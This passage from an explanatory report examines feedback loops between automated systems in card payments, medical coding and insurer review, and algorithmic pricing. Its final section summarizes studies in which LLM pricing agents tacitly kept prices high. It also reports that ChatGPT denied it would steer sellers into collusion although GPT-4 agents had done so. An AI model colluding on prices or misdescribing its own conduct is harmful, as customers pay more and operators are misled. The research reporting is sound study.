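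The ratio can rise without any additional fraud. Suppose a merchant has 1,600 cases and 110,000 completed payments in a month, a ratio of 1.45%. If banks become more cautious and completed payments fall to 100,000, while disputes over earlier sales keep arriving at the same rate, the ratio rises to 1.6% and the merchant is over the threshold. If the merchant then tightens its screen, it immediately completes even fewer sales, but the number of disputes may not fall for weeks. Tightening can therefore raise the ratio at first, and a program that adjusts the screen every week could easily overcorrect. Visa's fact sheet describes the rule but gives no evidence of how merchants or banks have responded.

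Automated retries also link the two sides. When a bank declines a payment, for example because the customer's account is temporarily short of money, the merchant's software may submit it again. PayPal's *How to avoid excessive retries penalties* explains that Visa allows 20 retries in 30 days if the bank might approve the payment later, and none if it never will. Mastercard allows 10 retries in 24 hours and 35 in 30 days before it charges fees. Visa's fee for an excessive retry across regions rose from $0.15 to $0.25 on April 25, 2026, according to *Changes to Visa system integrity fees* (2026), a notice from the payment company Checkout.com.

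Retries can make the approval rate a poor proxy for the quality of a merchant's customers. Suppose a bank approves 84 of 100 purchases and declines 16. If the merchant retries each declined purchase five times without success, the bank has received 180 requests and approved 47% of them, although the customers are the same. A bank model that used this rate to judge the merchant would decline more purchases, which would cause more retries. Whether banks' models use the rate this way is not public.

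Retry software can also adapt to penalties. TabaPay's *Important Updates to Mastercard Merchant Advice Code (MAC) Program Standards* says that some systems avoided Mastercard's penalties by changing the payment amount before retrying. Under the updated rule, retrying a card that the merchant should stop charging can incur a fee whatever the amount.

Mastercard now also uses machine learning to influence retry timing. TabaPay's *Mastercard Authorization Optimizer Service Fee* describes a service that uses data from the whole network to recommend when a merchant should retry a payment declined for insufficient funds. PayPal lists recommended waits from one hour to ten days. The service could prevent many pointless requests, but it also adds a third adaptive system between the merchant's and the bank's. If several subscription companies receive the same advice about one customer, their programs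 could all try to charge the account at the same time, and the first payment might leave too little money for the others.

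## Medical claims: hospital coding software and insurer review software

Medical bills have no test like the chargeback, which usually settles whether a card payment was fraudulent. A US hospital and a health insurer can read the same patient's record and still disagree about how much the visit was worth. Providers (hospitals and doctors' practices) now use AI to write notes and choose billing codes, and insurers use it to decide which codes to pay for.

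### From a visit to a payment

After a visit, the clinician completes a note. A medical coder reads it and assigns standard codes for the diagnoses and services, and the codes go to the insurer as a claim. An office visit gets a level from 1 to 5, and the insurer pays more for more complex visits. For a hospital stay, the insurer often pays a fixed sum based on the category of the case. Many categories have a higher-paying tier for patients with complications or other illnesses, so one extra diagnosis can raise the payment for the entire stay.

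The insurer can pay the claim, deny it or *downcode* it, which means paying for a lower code than the provider billed. The provider can then send in the medical record and ask for the difference, and appeal if the insurer refuses. Some treatments also need *prior authorization*, the insurer's approval before treatment.

*Science & Tech Spotlight* (2026), from GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, describes the tools that providers use. An AI scribe records the conversation between patient and clinician and drafts a note for the clinician to check. Coding tools read the record and suggest codes to a human coder, and newer ones may assign codes on their own. In surveys by the American Medical Association, the share of clinicians using AI for notes or coding rose from 21% in 2024 to 28% in 2026. The Peterson Health Technology Institute's *Administrative AI* (2026), a report on a workshop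 with hospitals, insurers and federal agencies, cites a survey in which every large health system had adopted AI for clinical documentation.

Insurers use software to sort requests by complexity, support their reviewers' decisions and find claims with unusually high codes. Providers have software that drafts appeals against the results.

Few independent studies have measured how accurate the scribes and coding tools are. GAO adds that some scribes don't store the recording, which makes it hard for a hospital to check a note against what was said.

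### The proposed loop

In *Policy brief* (2025), Dai, Kvedar and Polsky describe a possible arms race between providers and insurers. In this scenario, fuller notes justify higher codes, so insurers pay more. Insurers respond with audits, automatic downcoding or lower rates in the next contract, while the best-equipped providers keep finding ways to gain more from their documentation. The brief's argument is based on earlier reports and includes no new data.

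Written out in full, with the later steps added, the loop has six places where something can move:

| Step | What moves | Who or what moves it |
|---|---|---|
| A scribe drafts fuller notes | More visits meet the unchanged rules for a higher level | The scribe, with the clinician's approval |
| A coding tool suggests more diagnoses | The cut-off for suggesting a code | The vendor or a hospital manager |
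| The average claim rises | The insurer's cost forecast and later its premiums | Actuaries |
| The insurer tightens its review | The cut-off for reviewing or reducing a claim | A manager, or a comparison with other doctors that updates itself |
| Providers adjust their notes | What a note must contain before the claim goes out | A manager, a vendor or software that tracks insurers' rules |
| Providers appeal more often | The smallest sum worth appealing | A manager, once software makes appeals cheaper |

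People adjust most of these thresholds. A scribe with fixed settings is not adaptive, but it can still be part of the loop if the managers on both sides adapt. Their decisions also slow the loop, since an insurer may have to wait for a contract to expire before changing its rates.

The loop is balancing for spending but reinforcing for documentation, because the insurer's response pushes spending back down while giving providers a reason to document even more. Suppose a level 3 visit pays $90 and a level 4 visit pays $130, and every clinic bills 60 out of 100 visits at level 3 and 40 at level 4, earning $10,600. Half the clinics then buy scribes and bill 50 visits at each level, so they each earn $11,000. The average is now $10,800 per clinic, so the insurer cuts all its rates by about 1.9% to bring it back to $10,600.

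After the cut, clinics with scribes receive about $10,796 per 100 visits, and clinics without them receive about $10,404. The second group has lost $196 without changing anything, and its obvious remedy is to buy scribes too. Once every clinic has them, the insurer needs a total cut of 3.6%, which returns every clinic to $10,600, less what it pays for scribes. Dai and colleagues expect a similar outcome for late adopters, who may miss the temporary gain and then work under the lower rates.

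### Office visits: small gains in the best study

The most informative study of scribes and billing comes from the University of California San Francisco. Holmgren, Fenton and colleagues (2026), in *Ambient Artificial Intelligence Scribes and Physician Financial Productivity*, analysed 1.2 million visits between January 2023 and April 2025 to 1,565 doctors, 698 of whom adopted one of two commercial scribes. They compared how billing changed for adopters with how it changed for the other doctors, which removes stable differences between doctors and trends that affect all of them. They measured billing in relative value units, the points Medicare (the federal insurance program mainly for people over 65) uses to price services.

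Adopters billed 0.04 more units per visit than the comparison predicts (95% confidence interval 0.02 to 0.07), or about $1.30 at 2025 Medicare rates. They also saw 0.80 more patients per week, and their total billing rose by 1.81 units per week, worth $3,044 a year per doctor. Part of this increase therefore comes from additional visits, which would cost an insurer money even if no code had changed.

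Doctors at UCSF chose whether to use a scribe, so adopters may have differed from non-adopters in ways the method can't correct for. Holmgren and colleagues also say they can't tell whether the additional units reflect more services, more accurate coding or *upcoding*, which means billing for more than the visit justifies.

Other estimates vary widely. mHealthSpot's *AI scribes boost doctor income by at least $167 per month* describes a study of more than 8,500 clinicians at five academic centres, about 1,800 of whom used scribes. Users saw 1.7% more patients a week. HIT Consultant called the same study's $167 figure minimal. The UCSF figure is about $254 a month, but UCSF was one of the five centres, so the two results are not fully independent.

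The figure that gets the most attention is much higher, at $1,004 gained per provider per month. The Peterson Health Technology Institute reports it for one health system, and *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) repeated it in October. It comes from a report on the return on investment of one company's scribe, and that company distributes the report. The UCSF estimate deserves more weight because it uses a comparison group and doesn't come from a company selling a scribe.

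Studies without a comparison group can also mistake older trends for effects of AI. Trilliant Health's *Increased Outpatient Coding Intensity Following Hospital Adoption of AI-Enabled Scribing* found a shift towards higher visit codes at six large health systems between 2018 and 2024. All six had publicly announced that they used AI scribes, according to TechTarget's *How AI scribes are shifting coding intensity reimbursement*. But the study period starts years before AI scribes were common, and the rules for choosing visit levels changed during it. Trilliant itself says the increase probably reflects better documentation under those rules.

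### Hospital stays: more diagnoses, similar treatment

Insurers have built much of their case on hospital stays, where a single diagnosis can be worth thousands of dollars. *Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026) examined claims to Blue Cross and Blue Shield insurers from April 2022 to March 2025. In the tenth of hospitals where the share of admissions coded as complex grew fastest, it rose from 46.8% to 59.8%, compared with a rise from 51.2% to 55.4% in the other hospitals. The researchers picked the first group for its growth, so some gap between the two increases was inevitable. That group also started lower, so part of its rise may have been catching up.

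The more telling evidence concerns anemia from blood loss after childbirth. Across the hospitals that increased their use of this diagnosis by more than 30%, the share of maternity admissions coded with it rose from 4.0% to 12.3%, while the share with a blood transfusion rose from 0.8% to 1.2%. The study calls the transfusion rate relatively flat, although it rose by half. That is still far less than the threefold rise in the diagnosis.

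Hospitals with little growth coded the anemia in about 8% of maternity admissions throughout. A hospital whose rate rises from 4% to 8% could therefore be correcting earlier under-coding. The further rise to 12.3% is harder to explain that way, although transfusions are an imperfect measure of real anemia because doctors can treat milder cases with iron.

One insurer then audited maternity cases at a hospital system where the diagnosis had risen from 2.9% to 23.5% of maternity admissions in two years. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met established clinical criteria. If the audit was sound, this is strong evidence that the hospital system overbilled, but the insurer chose an extreme example and had its own doctor review the cases.

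None of this establishes that AI caused the increase. Wennberg and colleagues did not record which hospitals used AI, and inferred its role from surveys, press releases and timing. They also cite federal inspectors who found a steady trend towards more severe codes in Medicare from 2014 to 2019, when humans did most of the coding.

*AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher Health Care Costs*, from the insurers' group Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, nevertheless estimated that $663 million in inpatient spending and at least $1.67 billion in outpatient spending nationwide may be tied to AI-enabled coding. According to Digital Trends' *There's another reason to scoff at AI*, the association published another estimate in September 2026 that more intensive hospital coding had cost its member companies about $942 million between 2023 and 2025. It also estimated that more than 55,000 additional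 complex cases had brought hospitals $653 million, or about $11,800 each. As with childbirth, bowel operations received more complex codes, but intensive care, transfusions and repeat operations did not increase at the fastest-growing hospitals.

Hospitals interpret the numbers differently. Shawn Stack of HFMA, an association for health care finance managers, said the association's earlier study confuses better documentation with aggressive coding. The American Hospital Association's *Fact Sheet* (2026) attributes much of the change to older, sicker patients and to simpler cases moving out of hospitals. It cites a rise of about 5% from 2019 to 2024 in the case-mix index, a standard measure of how sick patients are. But hospitals' billing codes determine that index, so more aggressive coding would raise it too.

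### Cigna's automatic code reductions

The best-documented response by an insurer is Cigna's policy R49, which took effect on October 1, 2025, and covers visits billed at levels 4 and 5. According to the wording quoted in a protest letter from the American Medical Association (2025), Cigna may lower the code by one level if the "encounter criteria on the claim" don't support the level billed. Cigna pays the reduced amount promptly, and the doctor can then send in the medical record to claim the rest, according to the American College of Radiology's *CMS NCD Updates and Coding Revisions*. In *Changes are coming to Cigna's code review policies*, written for allergists, ACAAI understood the policy to mean that Cigna would reduce codes without looking at the record first. Doctors whose claims consistently follow the guidelines can leave the program.

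A Cigna spokesperson told Becker's ASC Review (*What's new with Cigna?*) that the review would apply to about 3% of the doctors in its network, those who consistently bill higher levels than their peers. A rule that compares doctors with their peers can restrain individual doctors, but it does not stop a general rise in billing levels. Suppose an insurer always reviews the 3% of doctors with the largest share of high-level visits. If only a few doctors have scribes, they are more likely to be reviewed. If every doctor gets a scribe and every share rises by ten percentage points, the cut-off rises by ten points too, and the insurer reviews the same doctors as before. To stop the general rise, a manager would have to review more than 3% of doctors or lower the rates.

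It is unknown whether Cigna's cut-off works this way. The American Academy of Sleep Medicine complained in *Cigna temporarily pauses downcoding policy* that the company had not specified its algorithms. The academy also announced that Cigna had paused the policy entirely, but Becker's ASC Review reported in *Cigna in the headlines* that the policy had started on schedule, with a delay only for certain plans in California. Cantrell (2025), in *Cigna's downcoding policy gets pushback from physician groups*, also mentions only a pause in California, after the state's medical association questioned the policy's legality.

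Cigna said publicly that some doctors bill inappropriately high levels, and it did not mention AI. Other sources make the link to scribes. Insurers at the Peterson Health Technology Institute's workshop said that coding intensity rose as soon as providers switched on their AI tools. When the consulting firm PwC surveyed actuaries at 27 health plans for its 2027 cost forecast, nearly 70% ranked AI documentation and coding tools among their top three cost drivers, according to Digital Health Insights. This shows that insurers believe in the first half of the loop and act on that belief when they set premiums. It is poor evidence of how large the effect is, since insurers also benefit from blaming someone else for higher premiums.

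Opposition can also lead an insurer to move its threshold back. The Peterson Health Technology Institute says several insurers have paused, delayed or withdrawn such policies after objections from providers and questions from state regulators. Legislators in Missouri and Indiana introduced bills in 2026 to restrict downcoding by AI. The institute adds that nobody yet knows how the insurers' measures affect the total cost of care.

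A federal rule requires many government-funded plans to answer urgent prior authorization requests within 72 hours and others within seven days. The rule limits delay but not the use of software. Meanwhile, Medicare itself has begun to test AI-supported prior authorization for a few services in six states. Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund's *Big Insurance, Big Tech, and the Hidden Use of AI*, a paper from an advocacy group that wants the test ended, reports that one contractor in Washington state approved 47% of requests through March 30. That figure alone can't show whether the contractor stopped wasteful care or necessary care.

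### Cheaper appeals

The most solid figures on denials and appeals concern prior authorization, so they are only a rough guide to appeals of downcoded claims. The Peterson Health Technology Institute, citing the health-policy organization KFF, says that patients and providers appealed 12% of denials in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to traditional Medicare, and that 82% of the appeals succeeded. Out of every 1,000 denials, they therefore appealed 120, and the plans reversed about 98. They probably appeal the cases they expect to win, so the 82% success rate is weak evidence of how many of the 880 unappealed denials would have been reversed.

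Software could change which cases people appeal. Suppose an insurer reduces a payment by $40 and an appeal costs the clinic $25 in staff time. (The institute puts a provider's cost for one round of prior authorization at $20 to $30.) The appeal is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above 62.5%. If software cuts the cost to $5, a chance above 12.5% is enough. The clinic then appeals many weaker cases, and its success rate falls. A manager at the insurer who judges the accuracy of reviews by that rate could conclude that the reviews have improved and tighten them further.

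Participants in the workshop reported "bot wars", in which automated messages multiply the exchanges over a single request. One provider said of its review queue that "bots don't get tired of asking questions". These are anecdotes, and the workshop's rules kept the speakers anonymous. *AI-Generated Prior Authorization Letters* (2026) found that the letters were strong on clinical content but weak on administrative details, and a missing detail can easily lead to another round of exchanges. The Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund found patent filings by UnitedHealth subsidiaries that cover both sides of a dispute, including writing a request, denying it, appealing the denial and reviewing the appeal, though the filings don't show that anyone has used such a system.

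If the hospitals' and insurers' software cancel each other out, the work should increase while the results stay about the same. Two industry reports loosely fit this pattern. In an Experian Health survey, 68% of 204 billing specialists said their denial rates were higher than a year earlier, according to TechTarget's *75% of health systems face rising claim denial rates*. But TechTarget's *Hospitals write off $132B as AI fails to move the needle* cites data from the analytics company Kodiak showing that final denials, those that remain after any appeals, stayed at around 3% for three years. Insurers may be refusing more claims at first and paying them later. The survey and the Kodiak data cover different hospitals, though, and both come from companies that sell billing software or analysis.

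### How providers respond to tighter review

The evidence is weakest for the step in which tighter review by insurers leads hospitals to write different notes. In the Experian survey, 78% of respondents said insurers' policies were changing more often, up from 67% in 2022, and 64% said they would definitely or probably invest in AI for claims and denials. Some planned to automate how they track insurers' policies. With such software, an insurer's rule change could alter a hospital's claims without any manager deciding to change them.

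MDaudit (2026), another software vendor, reports that the average amount its customers had at risk in insurers' audits rose 157% to $49 million. Over the same period, the charges that providers checked with their own AI-driven audits rose 75%. The two increases fit the proposed loop, but they don't show that one caused the other.

In the same release, 70% of findings about modifiers (additions to a code that affect payment) in professional settings were opportunities for more revenue. A hospital that starts checking its claims because it fears an audit may therefore find that it has been charging too little, and raise its bills.

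Doctors' comments give some indication of their motives. *An Evaluation of AI‐Generated Clinical Notes in the OpenNotes Era* analysed discussions among clinicians and found that many valued scribes less for speed than for complete notes, help with coding and the wording that payment rules require. But that wording was useful long before insurers began to respond to AI, so the finding doesn't show that doctors changed their notes because of stricter review.

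### Accurate codes can still raise costs

Coding was unreliable well before AI. *Taming the Real-world Complexities in CPT E/M Coding with Large Language Models* (2025) cites federal inspectors who found that 42% of Medicare claims for visits in 2010 had the wrong code and 19% lacked proper documentation. Dai and colleagues point out that busy clinicians leave out long-standing illnesses and understate difficult decisions. A tool that records them may therefore simply make the bill correct. Insurers' software may likewise catch real overbilling, such as most of the anemia diagnoses in the audit.

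But more accurate codes don't necessarily make spending more accurate. Insurers and providers agreed on their prices when many notes were incomplete. If half of complex visits were billed as simple ones, the price of a complex visit may already include some compensation for the underbilling. Billing every complex visit at the old price would then have the same effect as a price increase. For this reason, the Peterson Health Technology Institute suggests lowering the prices of level 4 and 5 visits at practices whose coding suddenly becomes more intensive, and eventually revaluing the codes themselves. Limiting the adjustment to those practices would avoid the harm to clinics without scribes in the example above, but it would penalize a practice that had only corrected its records.

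Fuller notes can also benefit insurers. The government pays Medicare Advantage plans more for members with more recorded illnesses, so the same scribe that raises an insurer's costs in one line of business can raise its income in another. The American Hospital Association accuses insurers of objecting to fuller coding by hospitals while profiting from it themselves, and cites an estimate by Medicare's advisory commission that upcoding led to $40 billion in overpayments to these plans. In this part of the market, the government has to offset the effect of fuller coding, which it does by adjusting its payment formula.

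Hospitals and insurers can also use software to avoid disputes. Optum, a UnitedHealth company, worked with the Cleveland Clinic to test a system that checks requests for prescription drugs against the insurer's rules. Optum reported that appeals fell by 88% and denials for missing information by 68%. The system also links the two organizations' software, but it reduces the rounds of correspondence between them. It helps less when they disagree about what the patient needs.

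No published study appears to follow the whole loop, from the adoption of scribes through an insurer's tighter review to a further change in the same providers' notes. There is fairly good evidence that scribes raise billing slightly, and insurers have clearly tightened some reviews, but the UCSF data end six months before Cigna's policy began. Comparing doctors just above and just below Cigna's cut-off could show whether the reductions changed how they write their notes. This would require both Cigna's unpublished criteria and the doctors' records, and Cigna and the doctors are disputing payments that depend on both.

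## Prices: programs of competing sellers that react to each other

Unlike hospitals and insurers, which correspond about disputed bills, competing sellers can affect each other's prices without any contact, because each seller's program reads the other's posted prices and adjusts its own. The result can be an absurd price that both sellers want to correct, or a stable high price that suits them both.

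### A book about flies for $23.7 million

In spring 2011, a researcher in biologist Michael Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print classic of developmental biology, on Amazon. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, Eisen (2011) describes how he kept reloading the page and worked out the sellers' rules from their prices.

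Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its own price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one. Starting from the price that Eisen's colleague saw, these rules give:

| Step | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First visit | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| profnath adjusts | $2,194,440 | $2,198,177 |
| bordeebook adjusts | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
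| profnath adjusts | $2,783,492 | $2,788,232 |
| bordeebook adjusts | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

When Eisen looked again the next day, both copies cost nearly $2.8 million and were less than $5,000 apart. By the end of that day, the more expensive one cost $3,536,675.57. Each full round multiplied the price by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so the price doubled roughly every three days. Eight more rounds give a price within $50 of $23,698,655.93, the peak Eisen recorded on April 18. He never saw either program, but a match this close leaves little doubt about the rules they followed.

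Either rule is harmless against a fixed price. If the other seller had stayed at $100, profnath would have moved to $99.83 and bordeebook to $127.06, and then stopped. Together, the two rules had a loop gain of 1.268, so both prices kept rising. To cancel out bordeebook's markup, profnath would have had to undercut bordeebook's price by 21.3% instead of 0.17%. A 22% discount would have lowered both prices by almost 1% per round.

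Both rules probably made commercial sense. Eisen assumed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be slightly cheaper than the competition. He guessed that bordeebook had no copy and was relying on its good customer ratings to win an order, which it would fill by buying the book elsewhere. This would explain the markup. But neither program had a price cap to keep it from listing a book for millions.

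On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook followed at $134.97. Eisen assumed somebody had finally noticed. If both programs had kept using the same rules, the prices would have returned to their peak in about 51 days.

### Programs that learn to keep prices high

The booksellers' programs followed fixed rules. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) studied programs that learned their own rules in a simulated market through Q-learning, the trial-and-error method mentioned earlier.

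In the basic version of this market, two sellers set their prices at the same time in every round. Their products are similar but not identical, so a seller that charges more than its rival loses some customers but not all of them. If both prices are high, more customers buy nothing. Each unit costs 1 to make, and with the standard settings the first seller's share of potential customers is:

share = e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) / (e^((2 − p₁)/0.25) + e^((2 − p₂)/0.25) + 1)

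Researchers compare the programs' prices with two benchmarks. At the *competitive price*, about 1.47, neither seller could earn more in that round by changing only its own price. At the *monopoly price*, about 1.93, the two sellers together earn as much as possible. With 100 potential customers per round, each seller earns 22.3 at the competitive price and 33.8 at the monopoly price, which is 51% more.

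A Q-learning program keeps a table with an estimated value for each price it could charge in each situation, such as after a particular pair of prices in the previous round. After every round, it updates the entry for the price it has just charged:

new value = (1 − *a*) × old value + *a* × (profit this round + *d* × best value next round)

The learning rate *a* determines how fast the estimates change, and *d* is the weight given to future profit. The program usually charges the price with the highest value but sometimes tries another one at random. It has no information about its rival's plans, but since the next round's value depends on what the rival does then, the table can gradually reflect the rival's reactions.

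Calvano and colleagues found that competing sellers' pricing programs consistently learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. This also happened when the sellers had different costs or faced different demand, when their number changed, and under several kinds of uncertainty. If one program cut its price, the others punished it by cutting theirs for a limited time, and then all of them gradually returned to high prices.

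The market's formula shows why punishment can keep prices up. Suppose both sellers charge the monopoly price and one cuts its price to 1.65. It earns 41.2 in that round, 7.4 more than before, while its rival's profit falls to 19.5. If the rival responds and both charge the competitive price in the next round, the seller that made the cut earns 11.5 less than it would have at the monopoly price. A single round of punishment therefore costs that seller more than it gained from the cut, unless its program gives future profit a low weight.

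The punishment makes this a balancing loop around a high price, whereas the booksellers' programs formed a reinforcing one.

#### Slow learning and poor exploration

One objection is that this learning takes too long to matter in practice. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, tested seven other learning methods in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Most pairs ended up at competitive prices. But when neither program could work out what other prices would have earned, this took a median of 600,000 rounds, or 68 years at one price change per hour.

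The long learning time makes it less likely that pricing programs will soon discover how to keep prices high. It also makes the finding that most of them end up competing less reassuring, because a market could spend years in the learning phase, with prices that reflect neither outcome.

Another objection is that high prices can come from poor exploration rather than strategy. A program that rarely tries low prices may never discover that undercutting is profitable, and two such programs can stay at a high price without either punishing the other. In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) reviews this dispute and cites studies by Abada and Lambin and by den Boer and colleagues that found seemingly collusive results of this kind. Similarly, Asker and colleagues found that prices depended on whether a program also learned from the profits that other prices would have brought.

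Bichler and colleagues found support for the objection when two copies of UCB, a method that favours options it has tried less often, kept their prices close to the highest allowed. UCB learns only from its own profits and doesn't use the rival's past prices, so its high prices can't depend on a plan to punish undercutting. High prices alone therefore aren't evidence of strategic behaviour, though Calvano and colleagues also observed punishment, which is evidence of something more strategic in their market.

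Customers pay the same high prices whatever the cause, but knowing the cause helps predict how long those prices will last. Better exploration could end high prices that arose by accident but leave a punishment strategy in place.

### German petrol stations

Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) looked for the effect at real businesses, German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary, profit margins in local markets with two competing firms rose after both adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

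A loop between systems would produce this pattern. If one station uses a program and its rival's owner rarely changes prices, the program can undercut the rival without an immediate response, so the station has no reason to keep its price high. If both stations use programs, each can respond quickly to the other's cuts. Better demand forecasts should help a station whether or not its rival also has the software. The comparison therefore makes it less likely that the software raised margins simply by setting each station's price better.

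The main weakness is that the researchers could not see which stations used the software, so they inferred adoption from changes in how stations set their prices. Some stations may have changed their pricing for another reason, such as a new manager, and the researchers may have missed some adopters. Random mistakes of this kind would tend to hide an effect. A more serious problem would arise if something else, such as a change in local competition, altered the pricing patterns and margins of both stations at the same time. Both would then appear to have adopted the software and earned more because of it.

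Other evidence from real markets is consistent with an effect on prices but is less informative about loops. Lee cites work by Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion, in which sellers keep prices high without an agreement. In a study by Brown and MacKay, prices rose for all sellers even when only some had faster pricing technology. Pricing software can therefore raise prices without a loop between two learning programs.

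### Language-model agents

Pricing agents built on language models largely avoid the problem of slow learning, because they start with a general model already trained on a lot of text about business. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) put agents based on GPT-4 into the same kind of two-seller market for 300 rounds.

In each round, an agent received its instructions, its production cost, the results of up to 100 earlier rounds and the notes it had written in the previous round. It then wrote new notes and set a price. The agents adapted only through this history and their notes. They could communicate only through prices, and nobody told them that their rival was also a program.

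The researchers compared two sets of instructions, with 21 runs of each. Both told the agent to maximize long-run profit. One also told it to avoid actions that "undermine profitability". The other encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and mentioned that undercutting a competitor's price usually increases sales.

Prices rose above the competitive level under both sets of instructions. They were higher under the first set, and some exceeded the monopoly price. Under the second set, prices averaged 1.69 over the last 50 rounds, about halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. Agents with the first instructions also answered correctly when asked whether a lower price would sell more, so ignorance of this does not explain the difference. In a later test, telling agents to prefer early profits to later ones did not lower prices.

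#### Fear of a price war

Fish and colleagues used the agents' notes to study why prices stayed high. Of the 239 sentences that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. But a model's stated reasons may have little to do with its decisions, so the researchers also returned to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's notes with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent's next price was 0.039 higher on average, or about 9% of the gap between the competitive and monopoly prices. Sentences about undercutting lowered the next price by about the same amount.

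These experiments show that the notes influence prices, but a single sentence has a small effect. The replacement also erased the agent's other notes, which may have contributed to that effect.

The researchers then measured how each agent's price depended on both sellers' previous prices. Under the first instructions, a rise of 1 in an agent's own previous price was associated with a rise of 0.484 in its next price, and a rise of 1 in its rival's previous price with a rise of 0.103. If these figures described the agents' reactions exactly, a deviation shared by both sellers would shrink to about 59% of its size in one round, and prices would return to their usual high level after a disturbance, much as they did with Q-learning. But these are correlations from ordinary play, and a shock that both agents respond to could produce some of the same pattern.

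### Replications with other models

Fish and colleagues repeated the test in February 2026 with GPT-5.2, a newer and more capable model, and the first set of instructions. The average price was still well above the competitive level, at 1.79, about 70% of the way to the monopoly price. The median was 1.72. Average profit rose less, to about 43% of the way from the competitive to the monopoly level.

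Garra (2026), in *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, only partly reproduced the original results with a cheaper model, DeepSeek-V3.1. Prices ended above the competitive level in 76% of runs with the first instructions but in only 29% with the second, where the average price was below that level. These results support the original finding that the wording of the instructions affects prices, but not the claim that prices rise under both sets of instructions.

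Prices set by Garra's agents were also much more persistent. The corresponding figures for the first instructions add up to 0.996, so a deviation shared by both sellers would hardly fade. The two prices moved together, but little pulled them towards any particular level. This resembles the detector whose loop gain reached 1 in the worked example, and may explain why Garra's runs ended at such different prices.

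#### Unlike agents and more sellers

Competing companies often use different software. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, used agents based on DeepSeek-R1 to test whether prices stay high despite such differences. They instructed "patient" agents to maximize profit over a long period and "short-sighted" agents to maximize it over a short one.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
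|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted agent | 10% |
| Two agents with unequal access to past prices | 7% |
| A patient agent and a Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Unequal access to past prices lowers the price even if both agents still aim for high long-run profits. This fits the idea of a feedback loop, because an agent that can't see its rival's past prices can't reliably detect a price cut and so can't punish one. A difference in model size had little effect, because the larger model led and the smaller one followed.

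Lee's experiment with four sellers gives less reason to rely on such differences. It ran for 200 rounds and used the cheapest models from four companies, each set to the least reasoning it allowed. Lee measured the share of the extra profit from monopoly pricing that the sellers obtained. Four Claude agents obtained 79% of it, four Gemini agents 72% and four DeepSeek agents 24%. Four GPT agents obtained none because their prices drifted above the monopoly level and drove buyers away, so customers did not benefit.

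Four sellers can therefore keep prices high with some models but not with others, and the number of sellers at which high prices collapsed in Keppo and colleagues' experiment may be specific to their agents. Mixing models did not reliably lower profits either. Mixed markets with Gemini agents, which started with the highest prices, had higher profits than single-model markets of the same models, while those with Claude agents, which followed their rivals' prices down, had lower profits. Only a market with one agent from each company had significantly lower profits than the average single-model market.

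Punishment seems to have played a small part in some of these markets. Once prices had settled, Gemini agents responded to a new price cut with a cut of their own only about one time in five. In mixed markets, the other agents charged a few cents less than Gemini and still profited from the high price it had set. The high prices look more like the result of agents following a leader than of the threat of a price war.

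#### How the agents receive their information

How a company connects a model to its prices may matter as much as which model it chooses. Bichler and colleagues tested language-model agents in a market where the cheapest seller gets every customer, which makes the incentive to undercut strongest. Agents that set a new price every round after reading the full price history, including their rival's prices, could still keep prices high.

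The researchers then asked the model for a new plan only every 25 rounds. Each plan gave a probability for every possible price, and a program drew the actual prices from it. When these agents saw only summaries of how their own prices had performed, and not their rivals' prices, they moved towards competitive prices when playing against each other. This setup was also cheaper to run because it needed fewer calls to the model. The researchers made these changes together, so the results don't show whether the summaries, the hidden rival prices or the less frequent decisions made the difference.

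The agents in these experiments need hundreds of rounds instead of hundreds of thousands, so the objection about learning time does not apply to them. But the markets are small and artificial, with fixed costs and no new products, and the agents set every price without a manager. The results also vary too much with the model, the instructions and the information supplied to give a single estimate of how much such agents would raise prices in a real market.

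### Why a high price may not look like a fault

A stable high price depends on interaction, as the price of the fly book did. Suppose two sellers charge the monopoly price of 1.93 and one of them freezes its price there. The other would earn the most by cutting its own price to about 1.66, and would have no reason to raise it again. The high price lasts only while each program's price can affect what the other does next. Freezing one bookseller's price would also have ended the fly book's spiral, but it would have stopped the price from rising instead of leading to a cut.

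The two cases look very different to the companies involved. A bookseller who asks for $23.7 million will not sell the book, so the program has failed by its owner's standard. A seller whose program maintains a price of 1.93 earns more profit, which is what the owner asked for. If the intended design is "maximize long-run profit", there is no operational drift. Customers pay the higher price, but the harm to them shows up on the sellers' dashboards only as slightly lower sales. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) uses pricing programs as an example of systems that meet their specifications and still do harm together.

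A company may not know that its profit depends on a rival's reactions. Its records show prices, sales and margins, but a good margin could equally come from strong demand or low costs. Asking the model is unlikely to help. When Fish and colleagues asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller into collusion, it said no, although GPT-4 agents had kept prices high in the researchers' experiments.

Companies may have a reason to change programs if a rival's program earns more from the same high price. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini did the most to raise prices but earned less than Claude or DeepSeek. Similarly, when Fish and colleagues gave the two sellers different instructions, the agent whose instructions mentioned undercutting charged less and earned more. If every company chose the more aggressive instructions, prices would probably fall. But in the original GPT-4 experiment, prices stayed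 above the competitive level even when both sellers had those instructions.

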